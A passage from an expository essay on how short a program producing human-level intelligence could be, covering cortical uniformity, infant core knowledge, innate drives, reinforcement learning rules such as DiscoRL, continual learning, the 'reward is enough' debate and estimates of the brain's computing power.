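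Critics asked why, if the cortex is so general, the same functions appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and why damage to one small region can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that functions settle near the nerves that supply them, and that destroying a trained region destroys what it has learned. Strokes around the time of birth offer a test because they damage a region before it has learned much. In 2022 Elissa Newport and colleagues reported on young people who had lost the usual language areas in the left half of the brain this way. Their language had moved, but to the matching areas on the right rather than to arbitrary places.

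### Does the cortex really change jobs?

In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the classic studies of reorganisation and concluded that the cortex never takes on a truly new function, even early in life. They think injury or the loss of a sense strengthens inputs and abilities that were already present.

One of their arguments is that brain maps can make a spot seem to have taken on a new role. Scientists typically label each spot with whatever activates it most and ignore weaker signals. Suppose a spot responds strongly to the index finger and weakly to the middle finger. If the index finger is lost, the map will show the middle finger taking over, although the spot always responded to both. Makin's group had tested this by numbing volunteers' index fingers with an anaesthetic, and found that the index finger's region had been processing signals from the neighbouring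 fingers all along.

*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) studied a larger loss, scanning three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. When they moved their phantom hands, brain activity appeared in the same region as when they had moved their real hands, and the neighbouring lip region had not spread into it. Textbooks had long described the face region as taking over the hand region after an amputation.

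The amputation study doesn't show what a newborn's cortex can do, because the volunteers had used their hands for decades and a general learner may become permanently fixed once it has learned something. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity*, large-scale changes of function between the senses occur only in people who lack a sense from birth, and whether cortex can take on functions it did not evolve for is still disputed.

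Scans of infants provide mixed evidence. Tian and colleagues, in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, compared 475 sighted infants with 30 blind adults and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. The infants' secondary visual areas worked together with other regions in a pattern more like that of the blind adults. This suggests that sight normally shifts these areas away from an earlier, less visual state. But some of the infants' other connections were already more like those of the sighted adults.

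Makin and Krakauer have good evidence that adult cortex changes less than people thought. Their claim about infants is less certain, but it is the one that matters for the learning core. If an area can learn grammar because it already has weak connections to language areas, it is not blank, but those connections are far simpler than a built-in grammar.

### The case for many parts

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, calls intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He describes the mind as a system of interdependent parts, each specialised for an internal job. He compares them to organs such as the heart, which is specialised for supplying oxygen rather than for catching prey. An animal without a heart dies rather than just hunting less well, and Yudkowsky thinks removing an essential part of a mind would have a similar effect.

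He argues that this shared machinery is much more complex than the differences between people. If five genes built the five main parts of the eye, and each gene were present in only a fifth of the population, only one person in 5⁵, or 3,125, would have a complete eye. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone has. Studying what makes one person slightly cleverer than another reveals little about this machinery.

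Yudkowsky blames the early failures of AI partly on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all intelligence. He wrote this before neural networks trained by simple rules became the most successful kind of AI, but his warning about simplifying the brain's design still applies. For example, damage to the brain region for recognising faces can also affect other kinds of fine visual expertise, so if a builder left that region out because it seemed unnecessary, the machine might lack those other skills too.

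He took much of his argument from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who wrote that evolution does not inherently favour simple, general designs. Pinker brought similar ideas to a wide audience in *How the Mind Works* (1997), which described the mind as a set of mental organs that evolved to solve the problems our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced.

The best-known experiments behind this view use a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and the rule is that any card with an A must have a 3 on the back. To test the rule, people have to turn over the A and the 2, but few do. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that nearly three-quarters of students solved the same puzzle when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over nineteen. Cosmides reported similar success in 1989 with unfamiliar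 rules about who was entitled to eat certain foods. She concluded that people have evolved a special ability to detect cheats. But in 1995 Dan Sperber and colleagues got high scores with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by wording them to make it obvious what would break them. General reasoning may therefore explain the results.

Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested instead, in *Science* in 2014, that the cortex could look uniform while its parts do different things. They pointed out that decades of searching for a single operation performed everywhere in the cortex had produced no agreement. They compared the cortex to a type of computer chip made of repeated blocks that engineers can set to do many different operations. In a brain, these might include holding an item in memory for a few seconds or controlling where a signal goes next.

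### What infants seem to know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that people are born with several core knowledge systems, which cover objects, agents and their goals, approximate numbers, and the geometry of places. She later added a system for social partners. Each system is narrow but gives children a starting point for later learning.

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke tested whether infants of about four months see a partly hidden object as a single thing. They showed each infant a rod moving from side to side behind a block, so only the ends of the rod were visible. They repeated this until the infant got bored and looked much less. Then they took the block away and showed the infant either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap where the block had been.

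Infants tend to look longer at something new, and they looked longer at the two short rods, so they had apparently taken the half-hidden rod to be complete. They showed no such preference when the rod had stayed still behind the block. The infants therefore seem to have relied on the two ends moving together, rather than on the ends' alignment or matching colour.

In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues found that newborns instead looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had first seen two separate pieces. The ability to see a single rod appears at around two months if the block is narrow enough. It could mature on its own, or infants could learn it in their first weeks. Chicks show that a brain can manage something similar with very little experience. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a cardboard triangle, which the chicks treated as a companion.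 The chicks later approached a partly hidden triangle in preference to one with a piece missing.

In 2019, Chollet used Spelke's systems to design his ARC test. He argued that a test score reflects both how well someone learns and what they already know, so comparing people and machines fairly requires stating what both may know at the start. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet allowed knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, but excluded language and other knowledge from particular cultures.

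These priors, such as "parts that move together belong to one object", are easy to state in words. Applying that rule to the raw signal from an eye takes more code, because the program first has to find the parts and follow their motion. But a simple built-in cue can start a chain of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by Marblestone, describes a computer model that Shimon Ullman and colleagues published in 2012. The model starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the motion is usually a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands from these events. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model then uses hands, together with a built-in face detector, to learn to work out where someone is looking.

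### A general learner with innate drives

Marblestone thinks evolution put many such cues into the signals that train the brain. His essay presents a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing very little. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth. It produces reflexes, rewards and other signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns.

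The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can react to things that evolution never encountered. A scientist may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but no gene can describe that colleague. Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions. Marblestone explained this in December 2025 with the example of a spider, in an interview with Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*:

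1. The steering subsystem has its own crude vision, in a structure called the superior colliculus. When it detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, the animal flinches, which also counts as a negative reward.
2. A group of cells in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, tries to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs come from everything the animal has learned about the world.
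3. Inputs that help the prediction get stronger, and the others fade. The cells that represent spiders become good predictors.
4. Anything that activates those cells can now set off the reaction. In a person, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough.

The genome only has to specify the crude detector, the flinch and the rule for training the predictor. The concept of a spider comes from experience. The new fear then acts as a training signal itself, so the person learns to avoid places where spiders live without ever touching one. Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as laughing, crying and getting goosebumps.

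Marblestone expects the rewards to be more complicated than the learning rule because they have to encode knowledge about how a species lives. Squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk. A squirrel's rewards must therefore direct it towards acorns, and a child's towards faces and voices. Survival wouldn't work as a reward, because an animal that dies can't learn from the result.

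He cites three kinds of evidence. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and these send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to how closely each note matches the song the bird remembers from an older bird, but this response stops when the bird sings to a mate.

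The songbird is the most convincing example, because it shows a brain calculating a reward from something it has learned. The cell types are weaker evidence, since the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and hormones. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and admits Byrnes has not worked out all its biology or algorithms.

Byrnes emphasises the cortex, which he calls "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence". Marblestone puts more emphasis on training signals. He told Patel his hunch is that AI researchers have neglected specific signals, which in the brain might amount to "a lot of Python code". These might switch on at different ages, acting as a curriculum. He also said nobody knows what the cortex computes. One possibility is that each area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a missing word in the middle of a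 sentence or a sound from a picture.

### How long would each core be?

Yudkowsky counts 52 distinct areas in each half of the cortex. A table showing which of the 104 areas connect to which would take only about 11,000 bits, about a thousandth the size of Carmack's program. The length of the core depends much more on how much separate code each part needs. The next table uses invented figures for the amount of code per part to show the possible range.

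| View | Assumption | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| One general learner | One learning rule, simple rewards and a wiring table | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| General learner with innate drives | The same learner, plus 300 to 3,000 innate signals of 20 to 100 lines each | 7,000 to 310,000 |
| Many specialised parts | 52 areas with 100 to 10,000 lines each | 5,200 to 520,000 |

All of these would fit in the functional part of the genome, which has room for about 1.6 million lines of code. Carmack's few tens of thousands of lines could be enough for either of the more complicated designs if the parts are short.

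A machine may not need all the innate signals that people have. If most of them only make an animal behave like a member of its species, builders can ignore them. But if many also speed up learning, a machine without them will need more experience.

Experiments on faces show how researchers might separate these views. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that macaques raised without ever seeing a face developed patches of visual cortex that responded to hands but none that responded to faces, as one would expect of a general learner. But in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that when people blind from birth touched model faces, their brains responded in roughly the same place as the face region of sighted people. Something other than visual experience, probably the region's connections, must determine where it forms.

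Studies conflict on whether monkeys have an innate interest in faces. Arcaro's monkeys looked more at hands than at faces, but Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects from the start. If Sugita is right, the monkeys had an innate drive to attend to faces, as Byrnes's theory would suggest. Arcaro's finding instead suggests that monkeys may look at faces simply because faces have been useful to them.

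A detailed wiring map of a newborn mammal's brain would provide another test. Mountcastle's view would gain support if different cortical areas followed the same wiring rules before receiving signals from the senses, while the case for many specialised parts would be stronger if each area had its own precise circuits. Engineers could test the role of drives more directly by training copies of one learner in the same environment, some with a single simple reward and others with a rich set of innate signals, and measuring how much experience each copy needs to reach the same level of skill.

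## What would a minimal core have to do?

Engineers can't compare sets of drives in copies of one learner until they have a learner worth copying. Whatever its drives are, it has to do at least eight jobs:

- predict what will happen next
- work out which earlier actions led to a good or bad result
- plan by trying out actions in a model of the world
- explore
- keep what it has learned while learning more
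- form abstractions that it can use again
- learn from other agents
- generate its own reward

A builder may not need separate code for every job, because a learner that can do some of them may be able to learn the rest.

### Prediction

A network that predicts assigns a probability p to each thing that might come next. Its loss L is large when it gave a low probability to what actually came:

L = −ln p(what came next)

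Training moves each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − α × ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, and α, the step size, sets how far w moves.

A network with a single weight, w, can estimate the probability p that the next digit is a 1, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With w = 0, p is 0.5. If the digit is a 1, the loss is 0.69 and its derivative with respect to w is p − 1, or −0.5. With a step size of 1, w becomes 0.5. This raises p to 0.62, so another 1 would give a loss of 0.47. The same step works for billions of weights, because one backward pass through a network gives all the derivatives.

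With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to record what came next, given the predictions. Better prediction therefore means a shorter description of the data.

Prediction also provides more information per experience than reward does. LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a system gets a few bits from reward for some samples, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample from labels written by people, and millions from predicting the next frames of a video.

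Most of those millions of bits describe details a driver doesn't need, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes his remedy, in which networks turn the present and the future into short summaries and a predictor estimates the future's summary from the present's. The networks could make prediction easy by leaving every summary blank, so training also has to keep the summaries informative, for instance by making sure that their numbers vary from one input to the next.

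A builder has to include some rule for changing the weights, or the program can't learn anything else. The gradient step is a very short rule for doing this.

### Credit for earlier actions

Suppose a robot is learning to make tea and gets a reward when somebody drinks it, several minutes after the robot filled the kettle. Learning from rewards by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, published a way to connect the kettle to the reward in 1988. His method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect from each situation, or state, and corrects it after every step:

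δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and r is the reward during it. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Say the robot values "kettle full" at 2 and "water boiling" at 6. It switches the kettle on, which costs electricity, so r = −1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

δ = −1 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 2.4

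V(kettle full) = 2 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 2.24

Switching on the kettle turned out better than the robot had estimated, so the program also makes that action more likely next time, even though nobody has drunk any tea yet. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton describes the estimate as the learner's intuitive sense of how well it is doing. The learner's intuitive sense of what to do is called its policy.

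In the simplest version, the effect of a reward moves back only one state per attempt. If every estimate starts at 0 and making tea takes a hundred steps, the estimate for the first step doesn't change until the hundredth cup. A common improvement keeps a fading record of recent states and adjusts the estimate for each one by a share of δ.

Brains may use something similar. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reviewed recordings from monkeys' dopamine cells, which fired when the animals got unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, as they would if their firing tracked δ.

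### A learning rule found by search

People designed the temporal-difference update, but a program can also search for an update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method that learns both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale and published the resulting rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

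They searched over the weights of a meta-network, which reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and sets targets for the agent to learn from. Some of the agent's predictions have no meaning at the start, so the search can discover what is worth predicting. It works like this:

1. Give the meta-network random weights, which makes it a random learning rule.
2. Put many agents in separate games and use the same meta-network to update all of them.
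3. Measure how well the updated agents play.
4. Work out how each weight in the meta-network affected those scores, and adjust the weights to raise them.

In symbols, if θ stands for an agent's weights and η for the meta-network's:

θ′ = θ − α × ∂L(θ, η)/∂θ

η ← η + β × ∂J(θ′)/∂η

L is now the loss that the meta-network defines, J is the reward the updated agent collects, and β is a second step size. The search therefore uses one gradient step to improve another.

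Oh and colleagues ran the search on 57 Atari games and tested the resulting rule, Disco57, on two unfamiliar collections: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks, and that it became stronger when the search used more games and more varied ones. The predictions it invented anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent's policy was about to become.

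An independent test was less flattering. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-written rule that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 and that uses a form of the temporal-difference update. He also trained a new rule of his own, GREMLIN, on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The scores are averages over five agents, and higher is better:

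| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four of the six games. But Gaspard used small networks that read the Atari games' memory instead of the screen, and trained them for only 4 million steps, so his test doesn't contradict the published results, though it suggests that Disco103 isn't better in all conditions. GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all 26 games he tried, including these six, so a program can learn something about how to learn even from made-up worlds.

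Gaspard notes that the search for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores, and that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion game steps. A fair count of the core has to include either the finished meta-network or the search program with its 103 specially chosen games. Each is longer than the two-line update above. Someone also had to write the outer gradient step and decide what counted as a good score. Credit assignment can be learned, but learning it hasn't yet made the core shorter.

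### Planning

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. To plan, the robot runs many sequences of actions through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then looks at what happened and plans again.

With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹² sequences of twelve steps. AIXI would search all of them, then longer sequences, up to the end of its life. A practical planner can look three steps ahead, which means searching 1,000 sequences, and use V to estimate the rest.

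Small errors in the model also add up. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, a fifty-step prediction has about an 8% chance of being right throughout. Worse, a search for the best plan tends to pick plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) describes a method that makes the model slightly too optimistic about its plans and corrects the model as results come in. An optimistic plan either reaches the goal or produces the experience needed to fix the model's mistake. When the researchers made the model pessimistic instead, it succeeded less often than an existing method on both test tasks.

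The world model has to come from experience, but the search takes little code and may not need dedicated code at all. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a world model or search procedure. It solved more levels when they gave it extra computing steps before its first move, as one would expect if it had learned to plan.

### Exploration

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. That works when rewards are only a few steps away, but if reaching a reward takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a learner choosing at random will find it about once in 10¹² attempts.

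A learner can instead get an internal reward for surprise, equal to its prediction loss. This reward draws it towards things it can't yet predict, but can also leave it stuck in front of a television showing static. If each dot is black or white with equal probability, no predictor can average a loss below 1 bit per dot, so the static keeps producing reward. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television with randomly changing pictures in a simulated maze, and an agent rewarded for surprise learned much more slowly.

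Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991, which is to reward the improvement in prediction:

reward for progress = loss before learning − loss after learning

With invented losses for the toy:

| What the learner watches | Loss before (bits) | Loss after (bits) | Reward for surprise afterwards | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
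| New toy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Given a choice between static and a toy, a learner that seeks surprise will choose the static, because it stays unpredictable. One that seeks progress will play with the toy until it has nothing more to learn from it, then move on. However, a textbook in an unfamiliar language looks much like static to a beginner, so a learner that gives up as soon as progress stops may never start to understand it unless a teacher provides something easier first.

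Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, expect learners to acquire curiosity by themselves. They would give a learner free time between tasks, and if it used that time to explore, it would do better at the next task and get more reward. The learner would still need some initial tendency to try things, or it could never find out that exploring leads to more reward.

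### Old knowledge and new skills

A network stores much of what it has learned in shared weights, so a gradient step for a new task can damage an old skill. A network trained on French and then only on Spanish will lose much of its French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported training a network on thousands of tasks, one after another. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of photographs apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the two-thousandth.

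One way to reduce forgetting is to store old experience and mix it with the new. In Gaspard's experiments, each training batch for the learned rules contained 86 stored stretches of play and 10 fresh ones. Storing and mixing in old experience gets harder as more of it accumulates over a lifetime. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. Another idea is to give each weight its own step size, so weights that hold settled knowledge change slowly.

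None of these is reliable enough yet. Richard Sutton said in a lecture at MIT that researchers had needed reliable continual learning for forty years and still didn't have it (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

A learner also has to combine what it knows into larger units, such as reusable skills, which researchers call options. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an option has a condition for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping, and the learner gets a fixed internal reward for completing it. When making tea, boiling the water could be one option. If the task takes 300 hand movements with ten choices each, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of movements, but only 100,000 possible plans made of five options chosen from ten.

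A teacher can help create these units. In an example from Mikolov and colleagues, the teacher tells the learner to move and look, then to do both again. The second time, the learner sees an apple, and the teacher says this is called finding an apple. From one example, the phrase could mean moving and looking twice, so the learner needs examples of different lengths to work out that it should continue until an apple appears.

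Without a teacher, the learner has to decide which units are worth having. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) splits the learner into a fast part that acts and a slow part, called the Curator, that edits a library of model components. The Curator adds a component if its estimated value is positive and it works reliably on test goals, and removes components that are unreliable, redundant or useful for only one task. No builder can list in advance everything a learner will need, so the skills have to be learned, but the rule for choosing them probably has to be in the core.

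### Learning from other agents

A learner gets more from watching people if it can work out what they want. Suppose the tea robot thinks a visitor is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and she walks past the tea tin. If nine in ten coffee drinkers would do that, and only one in ten tea drinkers, the probability that she wants coffee is now:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A program may be able to learn this kind of inference. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes ToMnet, a network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict what agents in simple grid worlds would do. After observing many agents, it could infer a new agent's goal from a few examples. It also learned that agents can have false beliefs, although nobody had built that idea in.

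The grid worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose what ToMnet observed. A learner in a kitchen has to pay attention to people on its own. It could have an innate drive to do so, as children seem to, or it could discover that people are useful. Mikolov and colleagues propose first rewarding their learner for asking how to find an apple, then letting it discover that asking is faster than searching at random.

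A learning rule that works well for a single agent can work less well when other agents are learning too, because their behavior keeps changing. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found that Disco103 responded differently to adapting partners than MAPPO, a hand-written rule for groups of agents. The difference remained after 432 runs that tried other settings for learning speed and randomness. A learning rule can therefore depend on assumptions from the environments where a search found it.

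### Is reward enough?

At least part of a core's reward must be fixed, because a learner that could freely rewrite its reward could get the maximum score by doing nothing. LeCun's design has a fixed cost function, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage, and a trainable critic, which predicts future discomfort much as V predicts future reward. Such a machine could learn to value money without any code about money, because money helps it avoid discomfort later.

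This still leaves open which fixed goals would be enough for every task, and Carmack suspects that solving this problem needs one of his missing insights. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that many simple rewards might each be enough. They proposed that all the abilities people associate with intelligence serve the single goal of maximising reward in an environment.

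McGill University lecture slides on the paper *Reward is Enough* use Go as an example. Earlier programmers had treated shapes, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. DeepMind's AlphaGo was trained only to win, and became better at all of them. According to the slides, the natural world is rich enough for a simple reward to produce general intelligence, and some simulated worlds may be too, but most environments researchers use are not.

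Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim was "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and had been repeatedly asserted without specific evidence. He has a point, because for any behaviour someone can invent a reward that it maximises. Sutton told AIhub that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition", which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the claim more directly, arguing that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, perception, language and imitation, among other things.

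Other critics object to combining every goal into one number. Suppose an animal can choose a place with 10 units of food, a place with 10 units of water, or a place with 4 of each. If its reward is a weighted average of food and water, then whatever the weights, at least one of the first two places scores 5 or more and the third scores 4. The animal never chooses the third place, even if it needs both food and water.

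A reward that depended on hunger and thirst would solve this case. But a single number also hides which need is unmet, so a learner may have to start learning again when its priorities change. If it kept separate estimates for food and water, it could give them new weights instead.

When the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton why the paper didn't explain how to build models of the world, Sutton answered that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". This is a large concession for the minimal-code claim. A short reward function might be enough to specify what the machine should achieve, but the rest of the core still has to achieve it in a reasonable time, and AIXI, which also maximises reward, cannot be run.

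Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in 2025 with "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an essay described in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They want rewards to come from measured effects in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, instead of people's opinions of an answer. Users would help decide which measurements count. That partly answers the complaint about fixed priorities, but the reward system would continue to depend on people.

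Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a learner that discovers everything from its own experience. Its investors Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the learner will have no pre-training, so it would directly test his view.

### Complete proposals

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, thought general intelligence needed only a limited number of closely connected parts. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) planned to start with roughly the abilities of an animal and leave language and abstract thought for later. He believed the computers of the time were adequate.

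Mikolov and colleagues started with language instead. Their learner reads and writes text, and gets a reward of 1 or −1. In a simulated world, a scripted teacher rewards it first for repeating characters, then for giving commands that work, and later for completing whole tasks. LeCun's design is a set of connected modules for perceiving, predicting, evaluating, acting and remembering, with a configurator that adjusts the others for each task. Sutton's design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), has a cycle that keeps creating new skills.

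| Proposal | Built in | Learned | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Senses, actions, control of attention, one network for all knowledge | Concepts and skills, and eventually improvements to its own design | Some algorithms, which he withheld for commercial reasons |
| Mikolov and colleagues | Text input and output, reward, a memory that can grow | Language, skills, curiosity, new ways of learning | The learning algorithm |
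| LeCun | Six modules and a fixed cost | World model, critic, summaries of what it perceives | How to train the configurator and critic, and how to use short-term memory |
| Sutton | Learning rules and the cycle that creates skills | Everything specific to its world | Reliable continual learning and a way to create good features |

Mikolov and colleagues appear to need the smallest core, partly because they do not specify its hardest component. Their scripted teacher also counts as code, since engineers have to write it for the machine. They contrast their plan with Turing's but wrongly apply his estimate of sixty programmers to his child machine. That machine was closer to their idea than they recognised.

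OaK has the most detailed account of how a learner could keep getting more capable. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of one of Sutton's talks, lists five steps. Sutton illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby playing with toys, and for a rattle the steps might be:

1. Create a feature, such as "the rattle is making a noise".
2. Set a subproblem, which is to make the noise happen.
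3. Learn an option that solves it, such as picking up the rattle and shaking it.
4. Learn a model of the option, which predicts that shaking takes two seconds and ends in a noise.
5. Use that model in plans, perhaps to get a parent's attention.

Features from one round can become the material for the next, so the learner could build up from noises to toys to games. The blogger galtay, who wrote up a 2025 version of the talk, reports that Sutton rated progress on each part of OaK, with ratings ranging from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

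At MIT, Sutton said it was possible to imagine a core architecture of "something like five pages of code". At fifty lines a page and forty characters a line, that is 80,000 bits, less than a hundredth of Carmack's estimate. He also said he couldn't show large-scale examples, mainly because reliable continual learning was lacking, so five pages is an estimate for a program nobody has written.

Sutton and Carmack both expect a short core but disagree about how to find it. Sutton worked at Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, until 2026. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* reports that he left with Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab and follow "a slightly different path". Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods need fundamentally new ideas.

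### A core in pseudocode

The loop below combines the eight jobs. The lines marked `??` are the ones nobody yet knows how to fill in well.

```
weights = small random numbers
memory, skills = empty, empty
state = starting state

repeat for ever:
    seen      = sense()
    new_state = summarise(state, seen)               # ?? what to keep
    reward    = drives(new_state) + progress()       # ?? which drives
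    delta     = reward + 0.9 * value(new_state) - value(state)
    adjust value and policy using delta
    adjust model to reduce -log p(seen)
    add seen to memory
    rehearse(memory)                                 # ?? how to avoid forgetting
    goal      = choose_subgoal(new_state)            # ?? what is worth practising
    skills    = practise(goal, skills)
    skills    = remove_useless(skills)               # ?? what will be useful later
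    state     = new_state
    act(first step of search(model, skills, value))  # ?? how much detail to plan in
```

The code has no separate line for other agents, because they are part of what the learner senses. Any built-in tendency to watch them would go in `drives`.

The six marked lines are close to Carmack's guess of fewer than six missing insights, but another programmer could divide the work into three lines or twenty. All six have versions that work on small problems. The loop's length is a poor guide to the length of a working core, because `choose_subgoal` might take ten lines or a hundred thousand.

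## How much computation would human-level intelligence need?

A computer has to run whatever goes into the marked lines of that loop fast enough to be useful. To estimate the required speed, researchers usually try to convert a second of brain activity into a number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a computer's speed in FLOP/s is the number it performs each second.

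AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports estimates of the human brain's computing power that range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a brain's activity a program would have to copy.

### Scaling up from the retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with a piece of nerve tissue whose work computers could already imitate. The retina, a thin layer at the back of the eye, does the first stage of seeing. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

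10⁶ patches × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10⁵ and got 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). That is only about 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve cell, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on efficient programs that would do the work of whole groups of a thousand or so cells.

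Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to different light levels and anticipates where a moving object will be. The scaling step is uncertain too, because the brain could be anything from a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, nerve cells, synapses or energy. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of nerve cells and got 10¹³.

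Moravec checked his estimate against chess in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was about as fast as a 3-million-MIPS machine, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as unnatural as chess. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and in 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a strong tournament on a mobile phone while examining about 20,000. The same reasoning applied to the phone would give an estimate for the brain thousands of times lower, so the result depends more on the efficiency of the chess program than on the power of the brain.

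### Counting spikes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes four ways to estimate that power: modelling the brain's mechanisms, comparing parts of the brain with AI systems that do similar work, applying physical limits on energy, and measuring how fast the brain moves information. All four look for an amount of computation that would be enough, but a smaller amount might also do, because a better design could need less than the brain uses.

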